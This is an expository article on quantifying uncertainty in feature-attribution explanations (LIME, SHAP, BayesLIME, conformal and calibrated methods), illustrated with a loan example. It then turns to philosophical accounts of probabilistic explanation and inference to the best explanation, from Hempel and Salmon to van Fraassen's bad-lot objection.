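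### How LIME and SHAP produce a score

LIME fits a linear formula to the model's outputs on randomly altered copies of the applicant's file, with more weight on copies that resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the scores. In the notation of Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, they are the numbers φ that minimise

Σ π(z) · [ f(z) − φᵀz ]²

The sum is over the copies z. For each copy, f(z) is the model's output, φᵀz is the linear formula's output, and π(z) is the copy's weight.

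KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, minimises the same sum with different weights. Each copy keeps some of the applicant's values and replaces the rest, and its weight depends only on how many it keeps. With ten inputs, a copy that keeps one or nine values has 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. If the software tries every combination, these weights produce the exact Shapley values. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, but 20 have about a million, so in practice the software tries a random sample.

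Both methods can therefore give different scores when run twice on the same applicant. Suppose that in one batch of 100 copies, those with low debt also happen to have long payment histories. The formula will then include part of the effect of payment history in the score for debt, and the next batch may produce the opposite error. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random sequence, makes the scores identical every time, but only by repeating the errors of one batch.

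### Rerunning the method, and Bayesian versions of it

The simplest way to measure this error is to rerun the method with new random copies and change nothing else. Suppose that over fifty runs, debt gets an average score of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The score from a single run is then uncertain by about 0.10 either way, and the average of all fifty by about 0.014. Both uncertainties are relative to the score the method would give with unlimited copies.

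BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which Slack and colleagues developed, estimate the same error from a single run. They treat the scores as unknown quantities with a probability distribution:

φ ~ Normal(φ̂, V σ²)

Here φ̂ is the set of scores that ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP would produce. V shrinks as the number of copies grows, and σ² reflects how badly the linear formula fits the model's outputs. The distribution gives each score a credible interval, a range that contains the unknown value with a stated probability.

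Slack and colleagues tested the coverage of the 95% intervals by computing them from 100 copies and checking how often they contained the score from 10,000 copies, which they treated as the true score.

| Data | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (rearrest of 6,172 defendants) | 95.5% | 87.9% |
| German Credit (1,000 loan applications) | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| Handwritten digits, seven classes | 95.2–97.2% | 90.1–98.4% |
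| Photographs, four classes | 91.4–94.8% | 89.2–94.6% |

Slack and colleagues call both methods well calibrated, which is fair for BayesLIME, but on the loan data the BayesSHAP intervals missed about one time in ten, twice the stated rate. The models for COMPAS and German Credit were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. TreeSHAP can compute Shapley values for such models without sampling, which removes this source of error. The scores could still change if the bank retrained the forest on other data.

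Users can also choose in advance how precise a score should be. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many copies. BayesLIME uses a small first batch to estimate how many copies are needed. For images of the digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 5,000 copies at the loosest setting and went up to 20,000 at stricter ones, so any fixed number will be too many for some cases and too few for others.

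The interval shrinks toward zero as the number of copies grows, even if a linear formula describes the model poorly. For example, a model might refuse everyone above 40% debt and accept everyone below. A straight line can't describe that jump, but with a million copies LIME would still give a very precise slope. Slack and colleagues therefore measure the misfit separately. They used this measure to choose explanations for 15 images of digits, hid the pixels that each explanation ranked highest, and asked 31 people to name the digit. People got 30.7% wrong, compared with 25.7% when the explanations were chosen using LIME's own measure of fit. The difference suggests that the pixels ranked highest were somewhat more informative when explanations were chosen using the new measure.

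### Where the loan interval comes from

Error propagation works out how errors in the inputs to a calculation affect the result. It is one way to get the bank's figures for debt, 0.30 with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.44.

Suppose the model is linear and adds 0.02 to the risk score for each percentage point of the debt-to-income ratio. The applicant's ratio is 45% and the average is 30%, a deviation of 15 points, so debt contributes 0.02 × 15 = 0.30. In a linear model with independent inputs, this is also the Shapley value. The bank estimated the weight of 0.02 from limited data, with a standard error of 0.004. The deviation has a standard error of 2 points because the records are imprecise.

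The calculation multiplies an error in the weight by 15 and an error in the deviation by 0.02. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the contribution is approximately

(15 × 0.004)² + (0.02 × 2)² = 0.0036 + 0.0016 = 0.0052

The square root is 0.072, and 1.96 times that is 0.14, which gives an interval of 0.16 to 0.44. The formula is first-order, so it leaves out the small effect of the two errors multiplying each other. Including that effect would add 0.000064 to the variance and leave the rounded interval unchanged.

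Whether the errors in the weight and the debt are independent matters more. If the bank estimated the weight from the same faulty records that contain the applicant's debt, the two errors might be correlated. A correlation of 0.5 would widen the interval to 0.13–0.47.

Whether these errors count at all depends on what the bank is trying to explain:

| Question about debt | What is uncertain | Contribution |
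|---|---|---|
| What did it add to the score this model gave to this file? | Nothing | Exactly 0.30 |
| What would it add in this model if the file were accurate? | The deviation | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| What would it add with the true weight, taking the file as accurate? | The weight | 0.18 to 0.42 |
| What would it add with the true weight and an accurate file? | Both | 0.16 to 0.44 |

An applicant contesting the bank's decision is probably asking the first question, but the interval in the letter applies to a different one. A researcher studying why people default is asking the fourth.

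Even for the fourth question, the interval assumes that risk rises in a straight line with debt and that the average applicant is the right comparison. If the bank compared her with approved applicants, whose average debt might be 22%, the contribution would be 0.02 × 23 = 0.46, which is outside the interval. The standard errors don't measure how much the result depends on this choice of comparison.

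### Testing the propagation formula on neural networks

The same calculation works for any number of scores and uncertain quantities. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, write it as

Var(e) ≈ J Σ Jᵀ

Here e is the explanation, J contains the rate at which each score changes with each uncertain quantity, and Σ contains the variances and covariances of those quantities. In the loan example, J is the pair (15, 0.02).

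Chiaburu and colleagues compared the formula with simulations in which they repeatedly added random noise and recorded how much the explanations varied. They tested five attribution methods on two networks, one that recognises handwritten digits and one that predicts the fuel consumption of cars. When they added the noise to the weights of the last layer, the formula matched the simulation for every method at every noise level.

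When the inputs were noisy, the results depended on the method. Occlusion, which covers part of the input and records how the output changes, followed the formula on both tasks. On the car data, the results of two methods that use only the network's gradient (how fast the output changes with each input) did not vary when the noise was small. The researchers think this is probably because the network consists of straight pieces, so the gradient stays the same until the noise pushes the input from one piece to the next. The loan model behaves the same way, since its weight for debt is 0.02 whether the applicant's debt is 45% or 50%. An error bar of zero is then correct for the gradient, but it doesn't measure how accurate the debt figure is.

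On the digits, all four gradient-based methods varied just as much under tiny noise as under larger noise, so the formula predicted far too little variation. The problem disappeared when the researchers removed the ReLUs, which turn negative numbers into zero. They suggest that users report an interval when the formula and simulation agree, and suspect the explanation method when the two disagree. This seems a sensible check, though they averaged over only ten cases per dataset and used only normally distributed noise.

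Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, adapted the formula to networks with randomly disabled connections. They compared the variances it predicted for the 11 inputs in wine-quality data with those from simulation. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was about 0.98 for three methods that involve no sampling. It was 0.12 for LIME and practically zero for a sampling version of SHAP, whose own randomness the formula does not include.

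### Other data and other models

A bank that wants to know how debt affects default in general also has to consider that different data would have produced a different model. A common approach is to draw many random subsets of the data, fit a model to each and report the range of the attributions. In *But Are You Sure?*, Marx and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a known true explanation. Each dataset had 100 examples and three inputs, two of them almost identical (correlation 0.99). Intervals meant to contain the true importance 95% of the time contained it only 51% of the time.

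In one of their illustrations, only the first of the two similar inputs affected the outcome, but the fitted models consistently underestimated its importance. This is probably because the fitting method, ridge regression, penalizes one large weight more than several small ones, so it assigns some of the first input's importance to the near-copy. Every refit has the same error, so the results are similar and the interval is narrow but in the wrong place.

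Marx and colleagues propose three alternatives. Their frequentist method considers every model whose error on the data is within a set tolerance of the best model's error, and reports the lowest and highest attribution among them. It finds these extremes by retraining the model with a goal that rewards both accuracy and a higher (or lower) attribution for debt. The tolerance comes from worst-case results in learning theory, so the intervals tend to be wide.

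The Bayesian method needs a prior, a probability distribution over models that expresses what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. It updates the prior on the data, draws models from the result, explains each one and takes the middle 95% of the attributions.

For many neural networks, exact updating is too expensive. The third method avoids it by using conformal prediction, a family of techniques that set the width of an interval from the errors made on test cases. Since nobody knows the true explanation of real data, the software creates test cases for which it does:

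1. It draws a model from the prior and computes its attribution, which serves as the truth.
2. It uses that model to generate new outcomes for the bank's past applicants.
3. It trains a fresh model on those outcomes in the usual way and computes the attribution again.
4. It records the gap between the two attributions.

After 100 rounds, the software takes the 96th smallest gap, then adds it to and subtracts it from the attribution from the real data to get a range. If that gap were 0.20, the bank would report a range of 0.10 to 0.50 for debt.

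| Method, with a target of 95% | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting on subsets | 51% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |

The Bayesian and conformal intervals did well here partly because they used the same prior that had generated the data. When Marx and colleagues gave the true weights a different average from the prior's, Bayesian coverage fell to 75%, while conformal coverage rose to 99%. When they changed the variance instead, both stayed above 95%. The conformal method therefore looks safer, but its guarantee also depends on the prior, and Marx and colleagues tested only two kinds of wrong prior in a linear problem with three inputs.

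No one can check coverage on real data, but the conformal intervals at least show which conclusions to avoid. Engine displacement, horsepower and weight clearly mattered for fuel consumption. For a protein dataset, the intervals supported almost no conclusions about which inputs mattered more, possibly because several equally good models use different inputs.

Medical images add further difficulties because image quality and equipment vary. *UbiQVision* (Dubey, Anžel and colleagues, 2025) measured the instability of SHAP on images from pathology, ophthalmology and radiology. It combined repeated sampling from a probability distribution with Dempster–Shafer theory, which gives each claim one number for how far the evidence supports it and another for how far the evidence leaves it possible. A region of a scan might have 0.4 for support and 0.9 for possibility, and the gap represents ignorance.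 A doctor who read these two numbers as the ends of a 95% interval would be mistaken, because the method does not guarantee that coverage.

### Calibrated Explanations

Another approach is to correct the model's probabilities first and then explain the corrected ones. A model is well calibrated if events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Many models are not, and Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrated Explanations*, argue that explaining a badly calibrated model faithfully may do more harm than good. (Two members of this team also worked on the 2026 survey of uncertainty-aware explanation.)

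Their method sets aside some past borrowers whom the model did not see in training. It fits a rising curve that converts the model's scores into default rates, and it does so twice, adding the new applicant once as someone who repaid and once as someone who defaulted. The two curves might give her a default probability of p₀ = 0.685 and p₁ = 0.735. This procedure, called Venn-Abers calibration, combines them into a single estimate:

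p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁) = 0.735 / 1.05 = 0.70

The weight for debt is the difference between this figure and the average probability after the software replaces her debt with other values. Suppose that lower debts give a combined estimate of 0.50 for that average, with an interval of 0.48 to 0.52. Debt then has a weight of 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, with an interval from 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18 to 0.70 − 0.48 = 0.22.

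This definition makes the weight easy to interpret, but the interval includes only the uncertainty about the altered files and treats the 0.70 for the actual file as exact. If the range for the actual file were included, the interval in this example would run from 0.165 to 0.255, more than twice as wide. The interval also has no confidence level such as 95%. Venn-Abers guarantees that one of the two probabilities is well calibrated, but that guarantee applies to predictions and not to the difference between two of them.

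Löfström and colleagues tested the method on 25 datasets with two kinds of tree ensemble, random forests and XGBoost. When they explained the same cases 30 times with the same model, the weights were identical except for rounding error. When they drew new training and calibration data each time, the variance of the most influential input's weight averaged 0.015 for XGBoost and 0.012 for random forests, similar to the variance of the models' own probabilities (0.016). They conclude that the method is fairly robust.

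The figures look less reassuring as standard deviations. A variance of 0.015 is a standard deviation of about 0.12. On the diabetes dataset the standard deviation was 0.12 to 0.13, while the largest weight in the example patient's explanation was only 0.11. On German Credit it was smaller, 0.05 to 0.07. Neither experiment tested how often the intervals contained the right weight. Löfström's *Calibrated Explanations for Regression* extends the method to models that predict quantities, and also attaches uncertainty to each weight.

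The same calculations can help an applicant decide what to change. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would alter the outcome, such as "with debt at 35%, you would get the loan". *Ensured* (Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary, 2024) points out that the model may be very unsure about the altered case. It introduces *ensured* explanations, which identify changes that make the prediction less uncertain, and a score that ranks the alternatives by uncertainty and probability.

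Suppose the bank lends when the probability of default is below 50%. With debt at 35%, the estimate might be 46% with a range of 36% to 55%. The change seems to secure the loan, but the bank could still refuse because part of the range is above 50%. The *calibrated explanations* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, describes a filter that would remove this change, because it keeps only changes whose whole range is on the other side of the threshold. A change can pass this filter and still increase uncertainty. With debt at 25%, a range of 30% to 42% would pass, even though it is wider than the applicant's current range of 68.5% to 73.5%.

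### Explaining why a prediction is uncertain

Other methods explain the prediction's uncertainty by scoring how much each input contributes to it. For a freelancer, the explanation might be that the prediction is uncertain mainly because of her income. The bank could then ask for more income records.

Such scores are easy to confuse with error bars on an explanation, because the same calculation can produce both. Suppose two credible models both start from a risk of 40% and add 10 points for the applicant's debt. The first adds nothing for income and predicts 50%, while the second adds 40 points and predicts 90%. Read as an error bar, this difference means that income could contribute anywhere from 0 to 40 points. It can also be read as a score, showing that the disagreement about the prediction comes entirely from income. Schiller and colleagues note that the two readings coincide only under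 certain conditions, including that the contributions add up to the prediction. They do not coincide for LIME or sampled SHAP, because part of the spread comes from noise in the method itself.

To evaluate such methods, Schiller and colleagues applied eight metrics to the wine data and to handwritten digits. The networks ran many times with random parts switched off, and the variance of each input's score became its share of the uncertainty. These are some of the wine results, where Integrated Gradients is a method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual one:

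| Metric | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between reruns, by ranking (best is 1) | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Agreement between reruns, by cosine similarity (best is 1) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Evenness of the scores (2.40 if all 11 are equal) | 1.70 | 2.38 | 2.36 |
| Change after small alterations to the input (lower is better) | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Rise in rank when an input takes an extreme value (higher is better) | 0.72 | −0.50 | −2.01 |

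SHAP's ranking of the inputs was essentially random from one run to the next, even though its scores in the second and fourth rows look excellent. The likely reason is that SHAP divided the uncertainty almost equally among all 11 inputs (third row). Lists of nearly equal numbers always resemble one another, so they score well on similarity and smoothness, but tiny differences decide the ranking. A user needs the ranking to choose which input to investigate, so these SHAP results were useless for that purpose.

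On the wine data, Integrated Gradients usually attributed more of the uncertainty to an input when the researchers set it to an extreme value. But when they inverted the colours of small patches in the digit images, those patches dropped in rank under every method. The wine results therefore don't establish that gradient-based methods generally find the source of uncertainty.

High uncertainty about a prediction can also indicate that its explanation may be unreliable. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) reports that explanations become unstable and unfaithful where a model's epistemic uncertainty is high. It proposes using this uncertainty, which takes little compute to estimate, to decide which cases need a more compute-intensive explanation method. The uncertainty can help sort explanations into more and less reliable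 ones, but it does not measure the error in any particular score.

### When a number counts as a measurement

Löfström and colleagues surveyed 46 papers and found that researchers report calibration, coverage and stability inconsistently. A reader can still check any interval by asking what quantity it is supposed to contain, what procedure produced it, and whether anyone has tested how often intervals from that procedure contain that quantity.

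BayesLIME passes, but only for a modest target, which is the score LIME would reach with many more copies. Refitting on subsets has a clear target and procedure, but it failed the coverage test on the artificial data. Calibrated Explanations defines its weight intervals exactly but doesn't state a coverage that could be tested.

The bank could test its own interval by simulation. It would choose a true weight and a true deviation, add random errors of the stated size to both, compute the interval and see whether it contains the true contribution. If the interval did so in 95% of cases, a thousand rounds would measure this coverage to within about 1.4 percentage points. The simulation would check only the arithmetic. To check the standard errors, the bank would have to audit a sample of real files.

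The audit might show that the errors differ between groups. Suppose nine in ten applicants are salaried and the rest are freelancers, and the standard error of the debt ratio is 1 point for salaried applicants and 6 points for freelancers. If the bank uses an interval of 0.14 on either side of the computed contribution for everyone, the interval contains the true contribution for about 97% of salaried applicants and 71% of freelancers. Overall coverage is still the 95% stated in the letter. For a freelancer with the same debt, the interval would have to run from 0.04 to 0.56 to contain the true contribution 95% of the time.

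## Putting a probability on an explanation being the right one

An interval shows how far off a score may be, but many explanations contain no score. A doctor or a repair technician, for example, names a cause, which may be the wrong one. People express that doubt as a probability that the cause is the right one. They easily confuse this probability with two other numbers: how probable the cause made the outcome, and how much it raised the outcome's probability.

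Suppose a bottling machine stops suddenly, without the usual grinding noise beforehand. The technician suspects either a worn bearing or a faulty control board. According to the repair records, bearings cause 60% of stoppages and boards cause 40%. Only 20% of bearing failures are sudden, compared with 60% of board failures. Out of 1,000 stoppages, bearings cause 600, of which 120 are sudden, and boards cause 400, of which 240 are sudden. Boards cause 240 of the 360 sudden stoppages, so the probability that a faulty board caused this one is 67%.

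Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line:

P(H | E) = P(H) · P(E | H) / P(E) = 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.36 = 0.67

E is the explanandum, the sudden stop, and H is the proposed explanation, the faulty board. P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before anyone takes the suddenness into account. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of E if H is true. The likelihood divided by P(E) is the factor by which H raises the probability of E. *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* calls this ratio explanatory power. Multiplying it by the prior gives the posterior, P(H | E), the probability of H given E.

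| | Worn bearing | Faulty board |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Likelihood | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Explanatory power | 0.56 | 1.67 |
| Posterior | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Only the posterior measures how likely each explanation is to be right. If the technician tells her manager that a bad board stops the machine like this 60% of the time, he may think the board is 60% likely to be at fault. That mistake does little harm here because the posterior, 0.67, is close to 0.60, but the two numbers can differ widely.

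### Hempel's statistical explanations

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel added a second model, inductive-statistical explanation, for laws that hold only most of the time, which his deductive model could not handle. Such a law gives the probability r that a case of kind F has the outcome G, so the fact that a particular case is an F makes G probable to degree r. For example, John Jones recovered quickly from a streptococcal infection because he took penicillin, and almost all such infections clear up quickly after penicillin.

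The number r is a likelihood, which Hempel attached to the step from the premises to the conclusion. In his view, "Jones will probably recover" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the evidence. He also required r to be close to 1, so that people who knew the premises would have expected the outcome, though he thought any exact cut-off, such as 0.8, would be arbitrary. Under this requirement, a coin's fairness can't explain why one toss came up heads, but it can explain why 10,000 tosses gave between 4,900 and 5,100 heads, because the probability of that is over 0.95.

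Hempel saw a serious difficulty with his own model. Suppose Jones was infected with a penicillin-resistant strain. Almost nobody with that strain recovers quickly after penicillin, so another argument of the same form, also with true premises, makes it practically certain that Jones did not recover quickly. Deductive explanations can't conflict like this, because true premises never imply both a statement and its denial.

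In another example, 95% of November days in Stanford are warm and sunny, which would explain a warm and sunny 27 November. But suppose the 26th was cold and rainy, and only 20% of days after a cold, rainy day are warm and sunny. Then a cold 27 November could also have been explained, with a probability of 0.8. Hempel found it disquieting that science could explain the weather whichever way it turned out.

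The two weather arguments put the same day in different reference classes, the groups of cases from which the probability comes. Hempel's solution was to require that the probability come from the narrowest class in which current knowledge places the case, unless the extra details don't change the probability. A sample of 10 milligrams of radon will almost certainly have decayed to between 2.4 and 2.6 milligrams after 7.64 days, and physicists can ignore its temperature because temperature doesn't affect radioactive decay. But they can't ignore a measurement of 2.7 milligrams an hour before the end, because the sample would need an extraordinary burst of decay to reach 2.6 in time.

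The probability in such an explanation therefore depends on what people know at the time, and new information can overturn it even if every premise was true. The rule is also hard to follow with limited records. The narrowest class for the bottling machine might be sudden stoppages, in hot weather, of machines of this model that are over ten years old. If the records contain only three such stoppages, the technician has to choose between a class that fits her machine poorly and one too small to give a reliable percentage.

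### Salmon and the case of paresis

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, rejected the idea that a good explanation makes its outcome probable. Almost all colds clear up within a week, with or without vitamin C. By Hempel's standard, the vitamin still explains Jones's recovery from a cold, because recovery is highly probable given the vitamin. The likelihood is high, but the explanatory power is 1, meaning the vitamin made no difference.

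Salmon proposed statistical relevance instead. A factor C is relevant to an outcome B in a group A if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

By this standard, a cause can explain an outcome and still leave it unlikely. The standard example is paresis, a late complication of syphilis. Only people with untreated latent syphilis develop it, but most of them never do. Suppose that 1% of a population has untreated latent syphilis and that 10% of those people develop paresis. The likelihood is then only 0.10, but the rate in the whole population is 0.1%, so the explanatory power is 100. The posterior is 1, because nobody without syphilis gets paresis. A doctor can therefore be certain that a patient with paresis had syphilis. But nobody could have expected the paresis, so on Hempel's account the syphilis doesn't explain it.

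Salmon used an example from physics to argue that an unlikely event can be explained even when there is nothing left to discover about why it happened. In an alloy of uranium-238 and stable lead, one atom decays during a certain minute. It decayed because it was a uranium atom, even though a given uranium atom has only about a 3 in 10 million billion chance of decaying in a given minute. According to physics, no further fact distinguishes the uranium atoms that decay from those that don't. The example answers the objection that syphilis seems to explain paresis only because we expect medicine to discover why some patients with syphilis develop it and others don't.

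For Salmon, a full explanation gives the overall probability of the outcome, divides the cases into groups that no relevant factor can divide further, gives the outcome's probability in each group, and identifies the group this case belongs to. The explanation need not make the outcome more probable. In one of his examples, a game uses two bent pennies equally often. One lands heads 90% of the time, the other 10%. If the second penny lands heads, naming that penny lowers the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Salmon accepted that the same facts that explain heads would also have explained tails, though he knew many people would find this odd. The encyclopedia also raises the more radical possibility that statistical theories explain only probabilities, never single outcomes.

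A symptom can be relevant to an event without causing it. A falling barometer, for example, makes a storm more probable but doesn't cause it. Salmon dealt with this by what he called screening off. Once we know that the air pressure has dropped across the area, the barometer reading doesn't further change the probability of a storm, so it has no explanatory value.

Screening off removes many false causes but can't establish the true ones. Suppose bearing wear and stoppages are correlated, but the correlation disappears once the technician accounts for temperature. Wear may heat the machine until it stops, or heat from another source may cause both the wear and the stoppages. The statistics are the same in both cases, but a new bearing would reduce stoppages only in the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a correlation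 between playing violent video games and aggression in the playground, which could also arise if bullying or parental neglect led to both.

### What the person asking already knows

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) define explanation in terms of causation. They describe a situation with equations that show what would happen if someone changed one factor. Roughly, X is a cause of E if E would not have happened had X been different, perhaps with some other factors held fixed. Forcing the barometer's needle up would not stop the rain, so the barometer has an explanatory power of zero on their measure.

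Halpern and Pearl's definition also depends on the person who asks. She knows that E happened but not which of several possible situations led to it. X explains E for her if X would be a cause of E in every one of those situations in which X is true, if X contains nothing superfluous, and if she doesn't yet know whether X is true. Their example, borrowed from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, is a Mr Johansson who worked with asbestos and developed lung cancer. A friend who knows about his job needs to hear that asbestos causes cancer, while a doctor who already knows that needs to hear about the job.

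Often a fact would be the cause in most possible situations but not all. Victoria has a tan and has been on holiday in the Canary Islands. She may have got the tan there, but if the islands were cloudy that week, she must have got it at a tanning salon. If the probability that it was sunny, given her tan and her trip, is 0.9, Halpern and Pearl call the trip a partial explanation with a "goodness" of 0.9.

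So the phrase "probably the right explanation" can hide two separate doubts, one about whether the proposed cause occurred and one about whether it produced the effect. Suppose a friend who sees the tan thinks it 70% likely that Victoria went to the islands. The probability that she went and got her tan there is then 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. The table for the bottling machine avoids this complication only by assuming that exactly one part failed. If a machine can have both faults at once, finding a bad board doesn't prove that the board stopped it.

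Halpern and Pearl also show how easily a new label can create an explanation. In their example, a television has sound but no picture. A faulty picture tube can cause this, but sometimes the picture disappears for no known reason. If the owner thinks both may have happened, the faulty tube is only a partial explanation, because replacing it might not bring the picture back. If he names the unknown cause and adds it to the model, the named cause formally qualifies as an explanation. Halpern and Pearl compare this with appeals to gods and with the names doctors give to clusters of symptoms. A technician who writes "transient fault" in the log may also be naming an unknown cause.

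### When the most probable explanation is a poor one

Researchers in artificial intelligence have often treated the explanation with the highest posterior probability as the best one. *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, an earlier paper that Halpern co-wrote, tests this idea on a bag of 100 coins. Ninety-nine of them land heads 90% of the time, and one lands tails 90% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it, and gets tails.

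| | Heads-biased coin | Tails-biased coin |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood of tails | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Explanatory power | 0.93 | 8.33 |
| Posterior | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The coin is probably heads-biased, but a heads bias hardly explains why it landed tails, and the result makes that bias slightly less probable. A tails bias would explain the result very well but is improbable. The paper proposes reporting explanatory power and the prior as a pair, and ranking one explanation above another only if it is at least as good on both. Here neither explanation ranks above the other, so the user has to decide which number matters more. The posterior seems the right guide for someone deciding whether to throw the coin away as tails-biased.

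Measuring explanatory power as a ratio also affects the comparison. Gärdenfors used the difference between the two probabilities. By that measure, raising a probability from 0.500001 to 0.51 counts about the same as raising it from 0.000001 to 0.01. Measured as a ratio, the first is a 2% increase and the second is a ten-thousandfold increase.

An explanation can also have a high posterior because it is vague. Rain is a more probable explanation of a wet lawn than rain with strong wind, because it includes every case of rain with strong wind. But if part of the lawn is sheltered, the wind may explain why that part got wet. "An electrical fault" is always at least as probable as "a faulty control board", but it is less useful to a technician deciding what to repair. Oxygen is almost certain to be present in any forest fire, but its presence explains very little about the fire.

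The opposite error is to split one explanation into many. In an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a patient with a symptom has an 80% probability of being healthy and a 20% probability of having a fatal disease. If he is healthy, he will take one of eight equally likely holidays. If a computer lists each holiday as a separate possibility, each has a probability of 10%, and the fatal disease, at 20%, becomes the most probable explanation of his symptom. A posterior probability is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which alternatives the analyst listed and how finely they were divided.

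### Making room for explanations nobody has thought of

The technician's calculation assumes that the bearing and the board are the only possible causes. A dip in the power supply, or something she has never heard of, could also have stopped the machine. Suppose she reserves a prior of 0.2 for such causes and scales the priors for the bearing and the board down in proportion, to 0.48 and 0.32.

She also needs the probability that an unlisted cause would stop the machine suddenly. She can't know this, because it depends on the cause. A power dip would nearly always stop the machine suddenly, but a slow oil leak almost never would. If the unknown likelihood is u, the posterior for the board is

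0.32 × 0.6 / (0.48 × 0.2 + 0.32 × 0.6 + 0.2u) = 0.192 / (0.288 + 0.2u)

| Unknown likelihood u | Bearing | Board | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The board's probability now lies anywhere from 0.39 to the original 0.67. If u is above 0.48, the board is probably not the cause. If u is above 0.96, the most probable explanation is one that isn't on the list. Across the whole range, the board is twice as probable as the bearing, so the technician should still check the board first if the two parts cost the same to check. The reserve changes only how confident she should be.

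The reserve of 0.2 is a guess, and a different guess changes the range. If the reserve is above about 0.26, for example, the unlisted causes could together be more probable than the bearing and board combined.

### Inference to the best explanation and the bad lot

Most people choose between explanations without assigning probabilities. They compare the explanations they have thought of and believe the one that explains the facts best. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, or abduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abduction, most philosophers agree that people often reason this way in science and everyday life, but dispute its exact form and whether it is justified.

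The philosopher Peter Lipton's influential version, quoted in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism* (Elliott, 2021), is that the explanation that would give the deepest understanding if it were true is also the one most likely to be true. The coin example shows why applying this requires attention to priors. The tails-biased coin would make better sense of the result, but it has a probability of only 0.08. Lipton's claim is plausible only if "deepest understanding" covers more than the likelihood, including how well the explanation fits what we already know.

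Bas van Fraassen raised the best-known objection in 1989. People can compare only the explanations they have thought of, and the true one may not be among them, so the winner may be just the best of a bad lot. To believe that the winner is probably true, they must already believe that the true explanation is probably on their list, and comparing the listed explanations gives no reason to believe that.

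The arithmetic supports van Fraassen here. The board can't be more probable than the list of explanations it belongs to, and it can be less likely than not even when the list probably includes the truth. When u is 1, the probability that the list includes the truth is 0.59, but the board's probability is only 0.39.

Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, identifies a much stronger premise behind the objection: the true explanation is always more likely to be among those nobody has considered. That premise is hard to defend for a common machine with few parts, and in the example with a reserve of 0.2 it is false for every value of u. But van Fraassen doesn't need a premise that strong. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, states the objection in a weaker form, which holds only that we may have no reason to think the truth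 is on the list. That is enough to undermine confidence in the winner.

Dellsén divides the replies into revisionary ones, which reformulate the inference, and reactionary ones, which hold that the objection is confused. Elliott reads Lipton's wording as a revisionary concession that the inference supports only a comparison between the winner and its rivals, not confidence in the winner itself. In the bottling machine example, the board is twice as likely as the bearing whatever the unlisted causes may be, but someone deciding whether to order an expensive new board may also need to know whether the board's probability is 0.39 or 0.67.

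Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, adds the condition that people must have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations before they draw the inference. A technician would have to read the manual and the fault history first, not just compare the first two faults that came to mind, so the inference comes late in an investigation. This seems good advice, but much of the difficulty then lies in deciding when such beliefs are justified. It also doesn't help a technician who has to act in the first ten minutes.

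Lipton and Stathis Psillos also gave a more ambitious reply. They argued that scientists' background theories rule out most conceivable explanations in advance, and if those theories are roughly true, the true explanation has a good chance of being among the few that remain. But van Fraassen can raise the same objection to the background theories, because scientists accepted them for explaining the evidence better than the alternatives known at the time. The reply works better for the technician, whose beliefs about machines have held up through thousands of repairs in which someone opened the machine and looked.

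Some philosophers argue that the objection unfairly singles out one form of inference, since any method gives poor results if it starts from a poor set of possibilities. Park (2023), in *The Supremacy of IBE over Bayesian Conditionalization*, makes this point against the Bayesian alternative that van Fraassen preferred, in which people revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule. The technician's first calculation followed Bayes' rule exactly, but it gave the board a probability of 0.67 only because it left out every cause not on the list. The point is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that probabilities avoid the problem, but the list may still leave out the right explanation.

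### Unconceived alternatives

Van Fraassen pointed out that the true explanation might be missing from the ones we consider. Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that history gives us reason to think it often is. Scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory when their evidence supported other theories just as well, including ones that nobody had yet conceived and that later scientists accepted. Physicists in 1850, for instance, could not compare Newton's theory of gravity with general relativity, which makes almost the same predictions for nearly everything they could measure. Stanford concluded that we should withhold belief from today's best theories because they probably also have equally well-supported rivals that nobody has conceived.

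In the terms of the machine example, Stanford argues that the reserve should be large for fundamental scientific theories. He also claims that the unknown theories in it would often account for the evidence as well as the accepted one does, which makes u high too. If so, a theory could be by far the best available and still be improbable.

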